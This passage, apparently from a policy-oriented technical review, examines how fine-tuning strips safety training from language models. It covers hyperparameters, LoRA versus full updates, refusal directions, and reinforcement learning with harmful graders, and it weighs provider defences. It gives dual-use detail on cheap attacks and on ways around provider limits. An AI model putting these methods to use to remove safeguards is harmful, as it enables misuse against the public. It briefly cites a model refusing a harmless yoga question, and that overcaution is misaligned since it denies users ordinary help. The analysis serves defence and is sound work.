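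Studies disagree about how the number of epochs affects safety. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) notes that Qi and colleagues saw harmfulness fall slightly between one and five epochs, while another study saw it rise with more epochs. It adds that researchers usually run each experiment only once, and that few had tested the learning rate or the optimiser. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026), going from one epoch to three seldom changed how often small models complied with harmful requests in English. Some, such as Gemma-3-1B and the Llama-3.2 models, had lost most of their safety training after a single epoch. When the tests were in the language of the fine-tuning data, longer training sometimes reduced compliance, perhaps because the models were becoming less capable.

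Kim and colleagues' results may reconcile some of these findings. At a high learning rate, their model left its safe region early and stayed outside it, so further epochs changed little. Researchers who use a high rate will therefore tend to conclude that epochs don't matter. At a lower rate, compliance fell from 15.56% to 8.56% with no loss of usefulness.

The evidence on batch size has a similar problem. *What is in Your Safe Data?* (2024) reports that training on 100 selected mathematics problems did more harm with batches of 10 or 20 than with batches of 50. But 100 examples give ten training steps per epoch in batches of 10 and only two in batches of 50. Unless the number of epochs makes up the difference, the result reflects the number of steps as well as batch size. Kim and colleagues' tests are more convincing here because they extended the slower runs.

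Better training settings do not always prevent a loss of safety. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes an attempt to make models more resistant to jailbreaks by training them on another model's answers, but jailbreaks became more successful. The researchers tried one to five epochs and learning rates across a twentyfold range. No learning rate improved safety overall, and neither did training every weight at a low rate. Poor settings probably cause a large part of the accidental loss of safety on standard instruction datasets, but some data reduce safety at any setting that still teaches the model something.

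### When the provider fixes the settings

The attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo succeeded with ten examples, even though OpenAI set every training setting except the number of epochs. But OpenAI presumably chose those settings to make fine-tuning work well, not to protect the safeguards, so the result does not show how much protection stricter settings could provide.

Kim and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on the ten examples from Qi and colleagues' second attack, which were not explicitly harmful. The model complied with 45.77% of harmful requests when trained with ordinary settings and none when trained with the best settings, with the same instruction score in both cases. So a provider can defeat at least one small attack by changing only the training settings. However, the experiment used only ten examples, and a real attacker could upload more.

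Murphy and colleagues also varied the data. They trained two open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, on sets of 5,000 examples, of which 10 to 100 were harmful. They used five learning rates and tested the models after each of five epochs. Harmfulness generally rose with the number of harmful examples, the learning rate and the number of epochs. Every attack did only limited damage when all three were at their lowest, and all reached about the same maximum at the highest settings. A provider could limit customers to low learning rates and few epochs, but an attacker who controls the training file can still add more harmful examples.

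#### Limits on epochs, steps and step size

A limit on epochs does not limit the total amount of training, because the customer also decides how many examples to upload. If a provider allows only one epoch, 1,000 examples still give as many steps as 100 examples would in ten epochs. The extra examples can be new or, unless the service removes duplicates, copies. On Bedrock, the largest permitted Claude 3 Haiku dataset has 10,000 examples, which gives 2,500 steps in one epoch with the smallest batches and 25,000 steps in ten epochs. By comparison, Llama-2 lost much of its safety in five steps. Amazon probably never meant its limits as a safety measure, and AWS marks the epoch limit as adjustable for Llama 3.1 and for Cohere's Command models.

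A limit on total steps would close this gap. AWS already limits steps for some of its image models, with a maximum of 20,000 per job on Amazon Nova Canvas. To work, the limit would have to count steps across successive jobs on the same model. It would also need a limit on step size, because doubling the learning rate can make up for halving the steps. A limit on step size alone mostly makes the attack longer. In the TAR runs, lowering the learning rate from ten units to five raised the number of steps from 66 to 126.

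Capping the learning rate α and the number of training steps T, or their product α × T, limits how far the weights can move, but choosing the cap is difficult. Explicitly harmful data did serious damage in five steps, and few ordinary customers could get useful results from so little training. Anthropic's sample code for fine-tuning Claude on Bedrock uses five epochs, batches of 4 and the default learning rate. With 100 examples, that makes 125 steps. A cap low enough to stop the five-step attack would stop the sample job almost as soon as it began. A looser cap could still reduce accidental damage and weaken attacks that rely on less explicit data.

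Warm-up, which gradually raises the learning rate at the start of a job, is a milder limit on short runs. AWS lets customers set the length of the warm-up for its Nova text models, with a default of ten steps, and warns that a small job may never reach the full rate. If the rate rises evenly from one tenth to the full value over ten steps, a five-step job gets the equivalent of 1.5 steps at the full rate. A provider could make warm-up compulsory, but an attacker could get past it with a larger training file.

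#### What the limits cost other customers

A cautious provider would want to limit epochs and learning rate, but honest customers may need to raise them. A limit on epochs would most affect customers with little data, since small datasets generally need more epochs than large ones, according to AWS. OpenAI tells customers to add one or two epochs if the model does not follow the training data closely enough, which it says is more common in tasks with a single right answer, such as classification. It also recommends a higher learning-rate multiplier if the model does not seem to be converging.

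Customers with a lot of data would suffer more from a limit on steps. OpenAI expects a similar improvement each time a customer doubles the number of examples, but if the number of steps and the batch size are fixed, doubling the data halves the number of epochs. With a limit of 1,000 steps, a model could be trained once on 4,000 examples in batches of 4, or on 256,000 in batches of 256. Kim and colleagues also found larger batches safer, so a provider that limits steps would do well to allow them.

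A low limit on the learning rate makes all users train for longer, which costs them more if the provider charges per epoch, as Google does.

Directly limiting how far the weights move can also reduce performance on the customer's task. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2025) analyses a strategy that keeps the new weights within a small region around the aligned ones. If the best weights for the task lie outside that region, training can't reach them, and shrinking the region can't improve the best available result. Kim and colleagues measured a loss in performance when they averaged the new weights with earlier ones during training. Moderate averaging cut compliance on Dolly from 15.96% to 2.70% and lowered the instruction score only from 4.46 to 4.33. Stronger averaging cut compliance to zero, but the score fell to 3.29. A standard penalty on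 weight changes did worse than moderate averaging, lowering the score to 3.81 while compliance stayed at 14.42%.

#### What the provider gains from control

Even loose limits can support other defences. *AsFT* (2025) compares its own method with two that protect a model by adding safety examples to the customer's data. Those two worked well only within a narrow range of learning rates, and harmfulness rose quickly outside it. A provider that sets the learning rate can keep it within that range, whereas someone with the weights can train at another rate.

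The provider's control over the settings also makes it harder for an attacker to search for the most effective combination. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for testing how well safeguards survive tampering, can automatically try many settings and keep the most harmful result that leaves the model useful, since a real attacker with the weights could do the same. Its documentation gives an example with 50 trials. At the average cost and times that Murphy and colleagues report, 50 hosted jobs would cost $2,500 and take 75 to 200 hours if run one after another. Fifty of their open-weight jobs, at about 15 minutes each, would take 12.5 hours. A hosted search is slower and leaves the provider with a record of 50 suspicious jobs, but the price would not deter a determined attacker.

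Even on a low-level training API, the provider executes every step, so it could reject learning rates above a limit or stop after a certain number of steps. Nobody can impose such limits once an attacker has a copy of the weights. Developers can only try to make the released weights slow to train, and long adversarial runs are the usual test of success. Rosati and colleagues designed one such method, SpecDef, which rescales parts of the network so that the model's answers stay the same but training is stable only with extremely small steps. They also proved that an attacker who knows enough about the method can restore fast training with an increase in model size that grows only linearly.

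## Low-rank adapters compared with updating every parameter

Hosted services often confine training to a small adapter, while an attacker with full weight access can update every parameter. Confining the attacker to an adapter might protect a model's safeguards if they were spread throughout its weights.

### How LoRA works

Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices (grids of numbers). Each matrix W turns one list of numbers, x, into another, Wx. Full-parameter fine-tuning can change every entry in W. LoRA leaves W alone and adds the product of two thin matrices:

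W′ = W + (α/r)BA

Here α is a fixed number that scales the adapter, not the learning rate as in earlier formulas, and r is the rank. If W is 4096 × 4096, then B has 4,096 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 4,096 columns. Training goes like this:

1. The software freezes W, fills A with random numbers and sets B to zero. BA is then zero, so the model starts out behaving exactly as before.
2. For each batch, the software computes gradients for A and B and updates only those two.
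3. The finished A and B are the adapter. The user can store them separately from the model or add their product to W permanently.

The rank limits how complicated the change can be. At rank 1, A is a single row a and B is a single column b, so the adapter adds α(a·x)b to the output. It measures one feature of the input, a·x, and shifts the output along one direction, b, in proportion. A rank-16 adapter has sixteen such pairs. Even a rank-1 adapter can change every entry of the weight matrix, but each row of the change must be a multiple of a.

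Each unit of rank needs 4,096 numbers in A and 4,096 in B, which gives these totals for one 4096 × 4096 matrix:

| Training method | Trainable numbers | Share of the full matrix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 8,192 | 0.05% |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 131,072 | 0.78% |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 2,097,152 | 12.5% |
| Full-parameter | 16,777,216 | 100% |

*LoRA* (2021), which introduced the method, reported up to 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters than full fine-tuning on the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Adapters can also be large. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (September 2025) reports about 3 million trainable parameters for a rank-1 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B and 700 million at rank 256, nearly 9% of the model's size.

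An adapter's performance also depends on which matrices it modifies. A model's attention matrices move information between positions in the text, while its MLP matrices process each position separately. Early users of LoRA often adapted only the attention matrices. Thinking Machines got much better results by adapting the MLP matrices, and found that attention-only adapters did worse even with the same number of parameters. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, trained adapters on random text to see how much they could store. On a small model, MLP adapters stored about 1.5 times as much as attention adapters of the same size.

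A customer can't tell from the rank alone how much an adapter can change the model. Google's "adapter size" setting may not be the rank, although its options look like ranks.

### LoRA attacks on open models

Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) showed early on that a LoRA adapter could remove a large model's safeguards. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, they attacked what was then the most capable open-weight model. They used one GPU and spent less than $200, including the cost of generating the training data. To fit the model on one GPU, they used QLoRA, a variant of LoRA that stores the frozen weights at reduced precision.

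| Test | Llama 2-Chat 70B | After the LoRA attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusals, 783 harmful requests | 95% | 0.6% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 0.82 | 0.83 |

The attack removed nearly all refusals without any measurable loss of ability. A person also read the tuned model's answers to check the refusal count. The model still rarely refused when given 103 copyright requests, a subject the training data did not cover.

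The cost soon fell much further. *Badllama 3* (2024) reports removing the safety training from Llama 3 8B in five minutes for under $0.50, and from the 70B version in 45 minutes for under $2.50, using standard methods on one GPU. More recently, Rosati and colleagues undid the safeguards of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b with an adapter on a single layer.

### LoRA against full-parameter training

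These attacks show that LoRA can be enough, but not whether full-parameter training would have done more damage. *TamperBench* has the broadest direct comparison, covering 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters, five of them with added defences. The researchers tried 40 combinations of settings for each attack on each model, and allowed the model to lose at most 10% of its score on a general-knowledge test. On a scale from 0 to 1, average harmfulness was 0.82 after full-parameter training and 0.81 after LoRA.

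Without the limit on lost ability, full-parameter training sometimes severely damaged the model. Qwen3-8B's score on the general-knowledge test fell from 59% to 18% when the search optimized only for harmfulness. Smaller runs suggest that LoRA attacks also work on larger models. Harmfulness rose to 0.86 on Qwen3-32B and 0.93 on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, each higher than on the 8B model in the same family.

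*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* includes a similar comparison on Llama-3.1-8B. After training on 100 harmful examples, the model refused no test requests under either method. An automated judge rated 94–98% of its answers unsafe after LoRA and 96–98% after full-parameter training.

Some studies do find a difference, but their results conflict on which method is worse for safety. *Token Buncher* (2025) reports that harmful training with LoRA preserved more of a model's general ability than full-parameter training but was less effective as an attack. However, it used the same learning rate for both methods. Thinking Machines found that LoRA works best at about ten times the learning rate that suits full fine-tuning, so an equal rate probably puts LoRA at a disadvantage. The *TamperBench* search avoids this problem by choosing settings for each method separately.

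*Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) found the opposite in LLaVA, a family of models that take images as well as text. LLaVA's training data happened to include some harmful samples, and the versions trained with LoRA ended up less safe than the fully fine-tuned ones. Removing those samples made the two methods' results similar. The researchers suggest that LoRA learns more readily from small amounts of data, including harmful data.

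A provider shouldn't count on LoRA as a safeguard. On the open models researchers have tested, an attacker limited to LoRA can, with well-chosen settings, damage refusal about as much as one who updates every weight. Outsiders can't run the same comparison on GPT-4.1 or Gemini because their fine-tuning services don't let customers choose between the two methods.

### Why a small update can be enough

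The best explanation is that refusal depends on a fairly simple feature of a model's internal activity. As a model reads a prompt, each layer produces a list of thousands of numbers, called its activations. We can treat this list as a point in a space with as many dimensions, where a concept may correspond to a direction.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a single direction that controls refusal in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. To find it, they took the difference between a model's average activations on harmful requests and on harmless ones. When they removed this direction from the activations throughout the model, it largely stopped refusing harmful requests. Adding the direction while the model read harmless requests made it refuse those too. One model declined to list the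 health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

Arditi and colleagues nearly eliminated refusal by editing the weights directly, making a rank-1 change to each matrix they edited. A rank-1 LoRA adapter can change a matrix's output in only one direction, but it could in principle represent the same change in any matrix it covers. The edit shows that a very small change can nearly eliminate refusal, but not that ordinary training finds that change.

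Later work suggests that refusal is more complicated. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including those made for safety reasons and those made because the model lacks an ability. Each kind had its own direction, but all seemed to share a common core. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises other research which found that families of directions could control refusal and that recognising harm was separate from refusing. *When Safety Routing Breaks* also argues for this separation.

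Restoring refusal is also harder than removing it. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* tested this on a Llama-3.1-8B model that had lost its refusals. Putting the original model's refusal direction back into its activations recovered little, but copying over the complete activations of one layer restored refusal if the layer was deep enough in the network. So a single direction may be enough to switch refusal off without containing everything the model needs to refuse.

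They also split the weight changes from short LoRA attacks on the attention matrices of four models into rank-one pieces, sorted by size. Deleting only the two largest pieces of each matrix's change brought refusal back to between 76% and 100%. Most of the damage was therefore in a tiny part of an already small update.

The damage is not always so concentrated. On Llama-3.1-8B, the same repair recovered 99% of the original refusal rate after a short attention-only attack, but only 74% when the adapter covered more matrices and 35% when training ran for eight epochs instead of three. It recovered nothing when the attacker deliberately spread the change over more pieces. Low-rank adapters make an attack possible with few parameters, but the provider may still be unable to find and remove the harmful part.

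*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that LoRA can also teach reasoning models to refuse harmful requests without compromising their reasoning.

### Restricting the layers as well

A provider could also freeze the layers where refusal seems to happen. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* tested this on six models. For each model, the researchers found the depth at which copying in the original activations restored refusal, then froze every layer up to that depth and repeated the attack. On Llama-3.1-8B, this froze 18 of the 32 layers.

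With 100 harmful examples, refusal still fell to between 0% and 3% on all six models. The attack now worked through the layers that remained trainable. Attackers did get somewhat less out of the restricted models. Freezing reduced the share of answers that the automated judge rated unsafe, in one case from about 90% to between 23% and 63%, partly because more answers came with legal or ethical warnings.

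Freezing works better against accidents than against deliberate attacks. When 5% of the training examples were harmful, the frozen Llama model still refused 74–92% of harmful requests and learned its intended task. When 15% were harmful, it refused only 8–14%. This defence would help a customer whose file contains a few harmful examples by mistake, but an attacker can upload a file with a higher proportion.

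The most extreme version allowed training in only the last one or two layers. Four models still lost nearly all their refusals, while two models from the OLMo-2 family kept between 33% and 96% of theirs. On the larger of these two, with only one layer open to training, the judge rated no answers unsafe. A severe enough restriction can therefore protect some models. The main experiments on ordinary tasks used the milder restriction, so they don't show whether a customer could still teach a model anything useful under the severe one.

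### When a small adapter is not enough

Thinking Machines compared LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning on Llama and Qwen models, tuning the learning rate in each case. LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction or reasoning datasets, provided the adapter covered all the layers, especially the MLP layers, and had enough capacity for the data.

Training low-rank adapters did worse than updating every parameter in three situations. Adapters on the attention matrices alone learned more slowly. Some runs with large batches also did worse, and raising the rank did not help. Adapters also began to learn less efficiently once the data exceeded their capacity, which happened sooner at lower ranks.

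A rough calculation puts most attacks well below that last limit. Tan and colleagues measured between 2 and 3.4 bits of storage per trainable parameter in LoRA adapters on a small model, compared with about 3.95 for full fine-tuning. At 2 bits per parameter, a rank-1 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B could hold about 6 million bits. Thinking Machines estimates that a model needs to store at most about 1 bit per token to memorise typical training text. Memorising 5,000 examples of 500 tokens each would therefore take at most about 2.5 million bits, which fits even at rank 1. The ten examples that broke GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards would use a tiny fraction of that capacity.

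Reinforcement learning needs even less capacity, because a score for a whole answer carries roughly one bit. In one of Thinking Machines' mathematics experiments, rank-1 LoRA matched full fine-tuning when training on 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, which supplied at most 320,000 bits.

A low-rank adapter may be too small for an attacker who wants to teach a model a large body of knowledge it lacks. By the same rough measure, a billion tokens of specialist text contain up to a billion bits, while a rank-16 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B holds about 90 to 150 million. We expect the adapter to fall behind full-parameter training in this case, but we infer this from capacity measurements, not from the results of an attack. A rank-256 adapter could hold the whole text, so the attacker might need a higher rank rather than full updates.

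Experiments with harmless facts support that qualification. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) trained a small Gemma model on new knowledge and found that the smallest adapters did slightly worse than full training, while higher-rank ones matched or slightly exceeded it. Zheng, Warichet and colleagues (2026), in *Learning New Facts with QLoRA*, taught Qwen3-4B made-up names for real places and the relations between them. The table shows the checkpoints closest to 95% accuracy on reworded questions, and how much of the original model's average score on unrelated tests each kept.

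| Training method | Accuracy on the new facts | General ability kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full-parameter | 76.1% | 96.9% |
| QLoRA, rank 8 | 79.4% | 97.5% |
| QLoRA, rank 16 | 93.3% | 89.9% |
| QLoRA, rank 32 | 94.6% | 73.3% |
| QLoRA, rank 64 | 90.4% | 38.8% |

Full-parameter training learned the fewest facts. But the dataset had only 1,938 training examples, too few to fill even a rank-8 adapter by the estimates above, so the differences probably come from how the training ran rather than from storage limits. Zheng and colleagues also note that their full and low-rank runs differed in precision and optimisation. Their results are evidence against assuming that new knowledge always needs full updates, but they don't show what would happen with a much larger body of text. Attackers would also face a tradeoff, because the adapters that learned the most facts damaged the model's other abilities.

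Knowledge that a developer has suppressed is easier to recover than knowledge the model never had. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that LoRA recovered supposedly forgotten information faster and more effectively than full-parameter training. For models trained without dangerous material, the evidence does not show which method works better. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) attacked such models with two full-parameter runs and two LoRA runs, but reported the average of all four.

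A hosted customer who wants to add a lot of knowledge may therefore run into the provider's limit on adapter size. If Google's adapter sizes are ranks, its maximum of 8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro would constrain that customer, but it would do very little to stop someone who only wants the model to answer requests it already has the knowledge to answer.

### Who holds the adapter

A provider that keeps the fine-tuned weights on its own servers can withdraw a harmful model whether the customer trained an adapter or updated every parameter. With adapters, the provider can keep one copy of the base model in memory and load a different adapter for each customer. To withdraw a harmful adapter, it only has to stop loading that file, and other customers' models don't change.

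A provider can't control a downloaded adapter for an open-weight model, and the adapter's small size makes it easier to spread. *Badllama 3* describes an adapter of less than 100 MB that anyone could add to their own copy of Llama to remove its safeguards instantly. A full copy of Llama 3 70B takes up about 140 GB at two bytes per weight. One person can train an adapter and share it with people who have no training data, fine-tuning skill or provider account. Lermen and colleagues kept their tuned weights private because they feared such misuse.

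## Reinforcement fine-tuning through an endpoint and with the weights

Supervised fine-tuning needs example answers, so an attacker has to upload the harmful text that the model should learn to write. Reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) needs only prompts and a way to score the model's own answers. The provider therefore has less to inspect, but training can only strengthen behaviour the model already shows occasionally.

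### One training cycle

OpenAI describes RFT as a repeated cycle of sampling, grading and updating:

1. The service takes a prompt from the customer's file.
2. The current model writes several answers. They differ because the model picks each piece of text at random, according to its probabilities.
3. The grader gives each answer a score, usually between 0 and 1.
4. The service changes the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.
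5. The service moves on to the next prompt with the updated model.

The customer supplies the prompts, the grader and a few optional settings. A prompt can come with a reference answer for the grader to compare against, but the model never trains directly on that answer. The provider writes the code that samples answers and updates the weights, and keeps the finished model.

In a harmful job, the prompts are requests the model should refuse, and the grader scores compliance above refusal. The customer doesn't have to upload any harmful answers, so a check of example answers would find nothing. *Token Buncher* compares harmful supervised training with harmful reinforcement learning on the same questions, and only the supervised runs needed answers. The provider can still screen the prompts and the grader, and the model writes the harmful text on the provider's own machines during training.

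### Why the starting point matters

OpenAI doesn't publish its exact algorithm. Its guide mentions only "policy-gradient updates", a broad family of methods that make an answer more or less likely depending on its score. A widely used member of that family is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which compares each answer with the others written for the same prompt. If answer i gets the score rᵢ, its advantage is

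Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Leaving out some terms that keep training stable, the loss for a group of G answers is

L = −(1/G) Σ Aᵢ log p(answerᵢ)

Lowering this loss makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable. An answer with an advantage of zero has no effect. For four answers and a pass-or-fail grader, the possibilities include:

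| Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.25 | 0.43 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1, −1, +1, +1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

When all the scores are equal, the formula gives 0 ÷ 0. Software commonly adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation, which makes the result 0. (The +1.73 comes from dividing by four when computing the standard deviation. Programs that divide by three get +1.5.)

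The model therefore learns nothing from four failures, which is consistent with OpenAI's warning that RFT cannot improve a model with a 0% success rate at a task. Developers who use GRPO to make models safer face the same problem, which *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) calls "advantage collapse".

An attacker counts an answer as a success if it complies with a harmful request. With a pass-or-fail grader, the safeguards would survive only if the model refused every harmful request every time, because every answer would then get the same score. The table shows how often a group of answers would include at least one compliant answer if the model complied with a small share of requests at random.

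| Compliance rate | Groups of 4 answers | Groups of 16 answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 14.9% |
| 5% | 18.5% | 56.0% |

At a compliance rate of 1%, 1,000 prompts with four answers each would give about 39 useful groups. Rare successes are also weighted heavily. When only one of G answers succeeds, its advantage is √(G − 1), which is 1.73 for four answers and 3.87 for sixteen. As the model complies more often, more groups contain a success and training speeds up.

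The limit is also less strict when the grader gives partial credit, because two failed answers can then get different scores. OpenAI recommends such graders to ordinary customers because a score that rises gradually helps identify which changes matter during training.

In practice, near-total refusal has not been enough to stop an attack. In *GRP-Obliteration*, Russinovich, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b on five sets of harmful requests. On four of them, the original model's attack success rate rounded to 0%. After reinforcement learning on prompts held out from one of those four sets, the success rate on that set was 86%. A benchmark score of 0% can include occasional compliance, and a grader may still score some refusals differently from others.

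*Token Buncher* proposes a defence that exploits reinforcement learning's need for varied answers. It proves that the training signal is at most proportional to the square root of the model's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its answers are. A model that gives almost the same safe answer every time therefore leaves the attacker little to reinforce. Only training Qwen2.5-3B to be predictable on a set of harmful prompts did not work well, because the effect did not carry over to all of the attacker's prompts. After an attack, the model's harmful score on HarmBench was 36.5%, compared with 45.8% without the defence. The full method uses reinforcement learning to make the effect more general, and adds noise that damages the model's abilities if an attacker pushes it towards unlikely answers. It reduced harmful scores after reinforcement learning attacks by 52.4% on average, while two defences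 designed for supervised attacks reduced them by 2.7% and 10.1%.

### What each service accepts as a grader

OpenAI's *Graders* describes a fixed set of types:

- A string check tests whether an answer matches or contains some text.
- A text-similarity grader measures how close an answer is to a reference.
- A model grader asks another language model for a score, following the customer's instructions.
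- A Python grader runs the customer's own code.
- A multigrader combines several of these with a formula.

The model grader has to be one of nine OpenAI models, so customers cannot use their own judge. The Python code runs in a sandbox without network access, and can run for up to two minutes and use up to 2 GB of memory. The uploaded code must be smaller than 256 kB, which at two bytes per parameter is enough for about 128,000 parameters, far too few for even a small language model. OpenAI also receives the whole grader, including any instructions to the judge, and can read it before training starts.

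Microsoft started with fewer grading options. In 2025, its *Reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) with Azure OpenAI o4-mini (Preview)* listed string checks, text similarity and a choice of two judge models, but no Python. *Run a grader*, a newer Microsoft reference page, adds Python graders. The 2025 service automatically paused a job when its cost reached $5,000, but the customer could resume it with no further limit.

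Amazon Bedrock gives customers more freedom. According to AWS's *Setting up reward functions for Amazon Nova models*, the grader can be a Lambda function, which is customer-written code that runs on Amazon's cloud for up to 15 minutes and can call outside services. The customer can also choose a model hosted on Bedrock as the judge. If a function gets its score from an outside service, Amazon can't tell from the function's code alone how that service computes it. Bedrock limits training data to 20,000 prompts, compared with 50,000 examples at OpenAI, but neither limit would hinder an attacker who needs only a few prompts.

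The providers' settings also differ in a way that affects the starting-point problem. AWS's *Create and manage fine-tuning jobs for Amazon Nova models* shows a field for the number of answers per prompt. Microsoft offered a less direct control, a multiplier from 0.5 to 3 on the computation spent exploring answers. A larger group of answers to a prompt is more likely to contain a rare success, whether the customer is teaching a model to solve hard problems or to stop refusing.

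On Tinker, the customer's own program scores the model's outputs, so the grader can be any code, another model or a person. The program can also supply an environment, a setting in which the model takes several actions and sees their results before getting a score. For example, the model might run a command in a terminal, read the error message and try again.

Only full weight access lets an attacker base the score on the model's internal activations, and none of the attacks described below needed that.

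### Where RFT is available in December 2026

RFT on closed-weight models has become hard to get.

| Service | Models | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | o4-mini | No RFT model left on the self-serve platform |
| Microsoft | GPT-5, o4-mini | GPT-5 offered only in private preview; o4-mini unconfirmed |
| Amazon Bedrock | Nova 2 Lite | Documented, but current status unconfirmed |
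| Tinker | Mostly open-weight models | Available |

OpenAI was due to shut down o4-mini, its only RFT model, on October 23, 2026, and has not named a successor for RFT. Microsoft may still run o4-mini jobs.

Amazon's guide explains how to run an RFT job on Nova 2 Lite, one of Amazon's closed-weight models. Bedrock is therefore the most likely place for an ordinary customer to find RFT on a closed-weight model, though a guide is weaker evidence of availability than a recently accepted job.

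### How much reinforcement learning damages safeguards

*Token Buncher* has the most direct comparison of reinforcement learning with supervised training. The researchers used both methods to attack three open-weight models, on the same hardware and with similar running times. They tried three learning rates for the supervised attack, and the table shows the most harmful of those runs next to the reinforcement learning run. The harmful score is the share of answers to HarmBench requests that an automated moderator judged unsafe.

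| Model | Harmful score: before | Supervised | Reinforcement | School mathematics: before | Supervised | Reinforcement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 13.8% | 39.8% | 45.8% | 81.0% | 40.0% | 78.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.8% | 44.0% | 45.0% | 89.4% | 49.4% | 89.2% |
| Ministral-8B | 21.5% | 43.8% | 56.5% | 73.0% | 43.2% | 75.0% |

Reinforcement learning removed somewhat more of the safeguards than supervised training did, but its main advantage was that the models could still do mathematics afterwards. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, whereas supervised training also makes it imitate the style and quality of someone else's answers. On a test of hazardous specialist knowledge that used openly malicious questions, Qwen2.5-7B answered 65% correctly after reinforcement learning and 52% after the best supervised run.

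The supervised attack did not always cause a large loss of ability, however. On Ministral-8B, the run with the lowest learning rate reached a harmful score of 42.8% and kept its mathematics score at 74.2%, though its score on a broader knowledge test fell by four points. On the two Qwen models, the lowest rate preserved more ability but produced a much weaker attack.

#### Training on a single prompt

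To test how little data an attack needs, Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft applied reinforcement learning to 15 open-weight models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, in some runs using only one prompt and no example answer. Training on that one prompt raised gpt-oss-20b's attack success rate from 13% to 93% on Sorry-Bench, which covers 44 categories of harmful request. Microsoft (2026) describes the prompt as relatively mild, with no mention of violence, illegal activity or explicit content. The model still became more permissive in categories unrelated to the prompt.

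They also compared the method with two ways of removing refusal by editing the weights. One was abliteration, which removes the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues identified. Their overall measure multiplies the attack success rate by the share of the original ability that the model keeps:

| Method | Average overall score |
| --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learning, many prompts | 81% |
| Reinforcement learning, one prompt | 79% |
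| Abliteration | 69% |
| TwinBreak, which deletes safety-related weights | 58% |

On gpt-oss-20b, however, abliteration had a slightly higher attack success rate than the one-prompt method on three of the five harmfulness tests, while the one-prompt method was well ahead on the other two. The one-prompt method also lowered the model's score for following detailed instructions from 0.69 to 0.59, although most other ability scores stayed level or rose.

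Russinovich and colleagues trained models whose weights they held, but their method only samples answers, scores them and updates the weights. Abliteration and TwinBreak require reading a model's activations and editing its weights directly, which a hosted customer cannot do. On this evidence, an attack that works through a training loop can match or beat attacks that require full access.

#### An attack through a hosted service

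In *Bait*, Huang, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) carried out such an attack through Tinker. They trained gpt-oss-20b using harmful requests from one dataset, BeaverTails, and had another model judge its answers before and after training.

| Test | Harmful score before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BeaverTails | 5.34 | 53.00 |
| AdvBench | 0.17 | 67.69 |
| HarmBench | 0.25 | 79.20 |

The scores rose even more on the two datasets that the attack had not used. The model's written reasoning also shifted from planning a refusal to planning to comply, although the grader had scored only the final answers. Subverting a model this way can cost as little as $20, according to the summary, which gives Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling as an example.

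The attacker needed neither the weights nor a computer able to run the model. But gpt-oss-20b is open-weight, so the attack did not give access to an otherwise unavailable model. It shows that a hosted loop gives enough control to remove safeguards, but not that a provider of a closed-weight model would accept such a job.

#### Testing a grader without reading it

Huang and colleagues also propose a way for a provider to detect a harmful grader whose code it cannot see. The provider secretly replaces some of the model's answers with openly harmful ones from a second model, then sends the whole group to the customer for scoring. It computes

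δ = mean score of the planted answers − mean score of the model's own answers

If δ is zero or higher, the provider treats the grader as harmful and reverses the sign of every score in that group, so training pushes the model away from what the customer rewarded. The planted answers themselves are not used in the weight update.

The defence was tested on small Qwen models that were learning an ordinary task while a minority of the prompts were harmful. Across three tasks, it reduced the average harmful score from 49.7 to 14.5, and average accuracy on the ordinary tasks stayed at about 68%. On two of the tasks, harmful scores varied widely between runs, so the protection was less dependable than the average suggests. An attacker who knew about the defence and tried to mislead it caused more missed detections but still could not train the model effectively.

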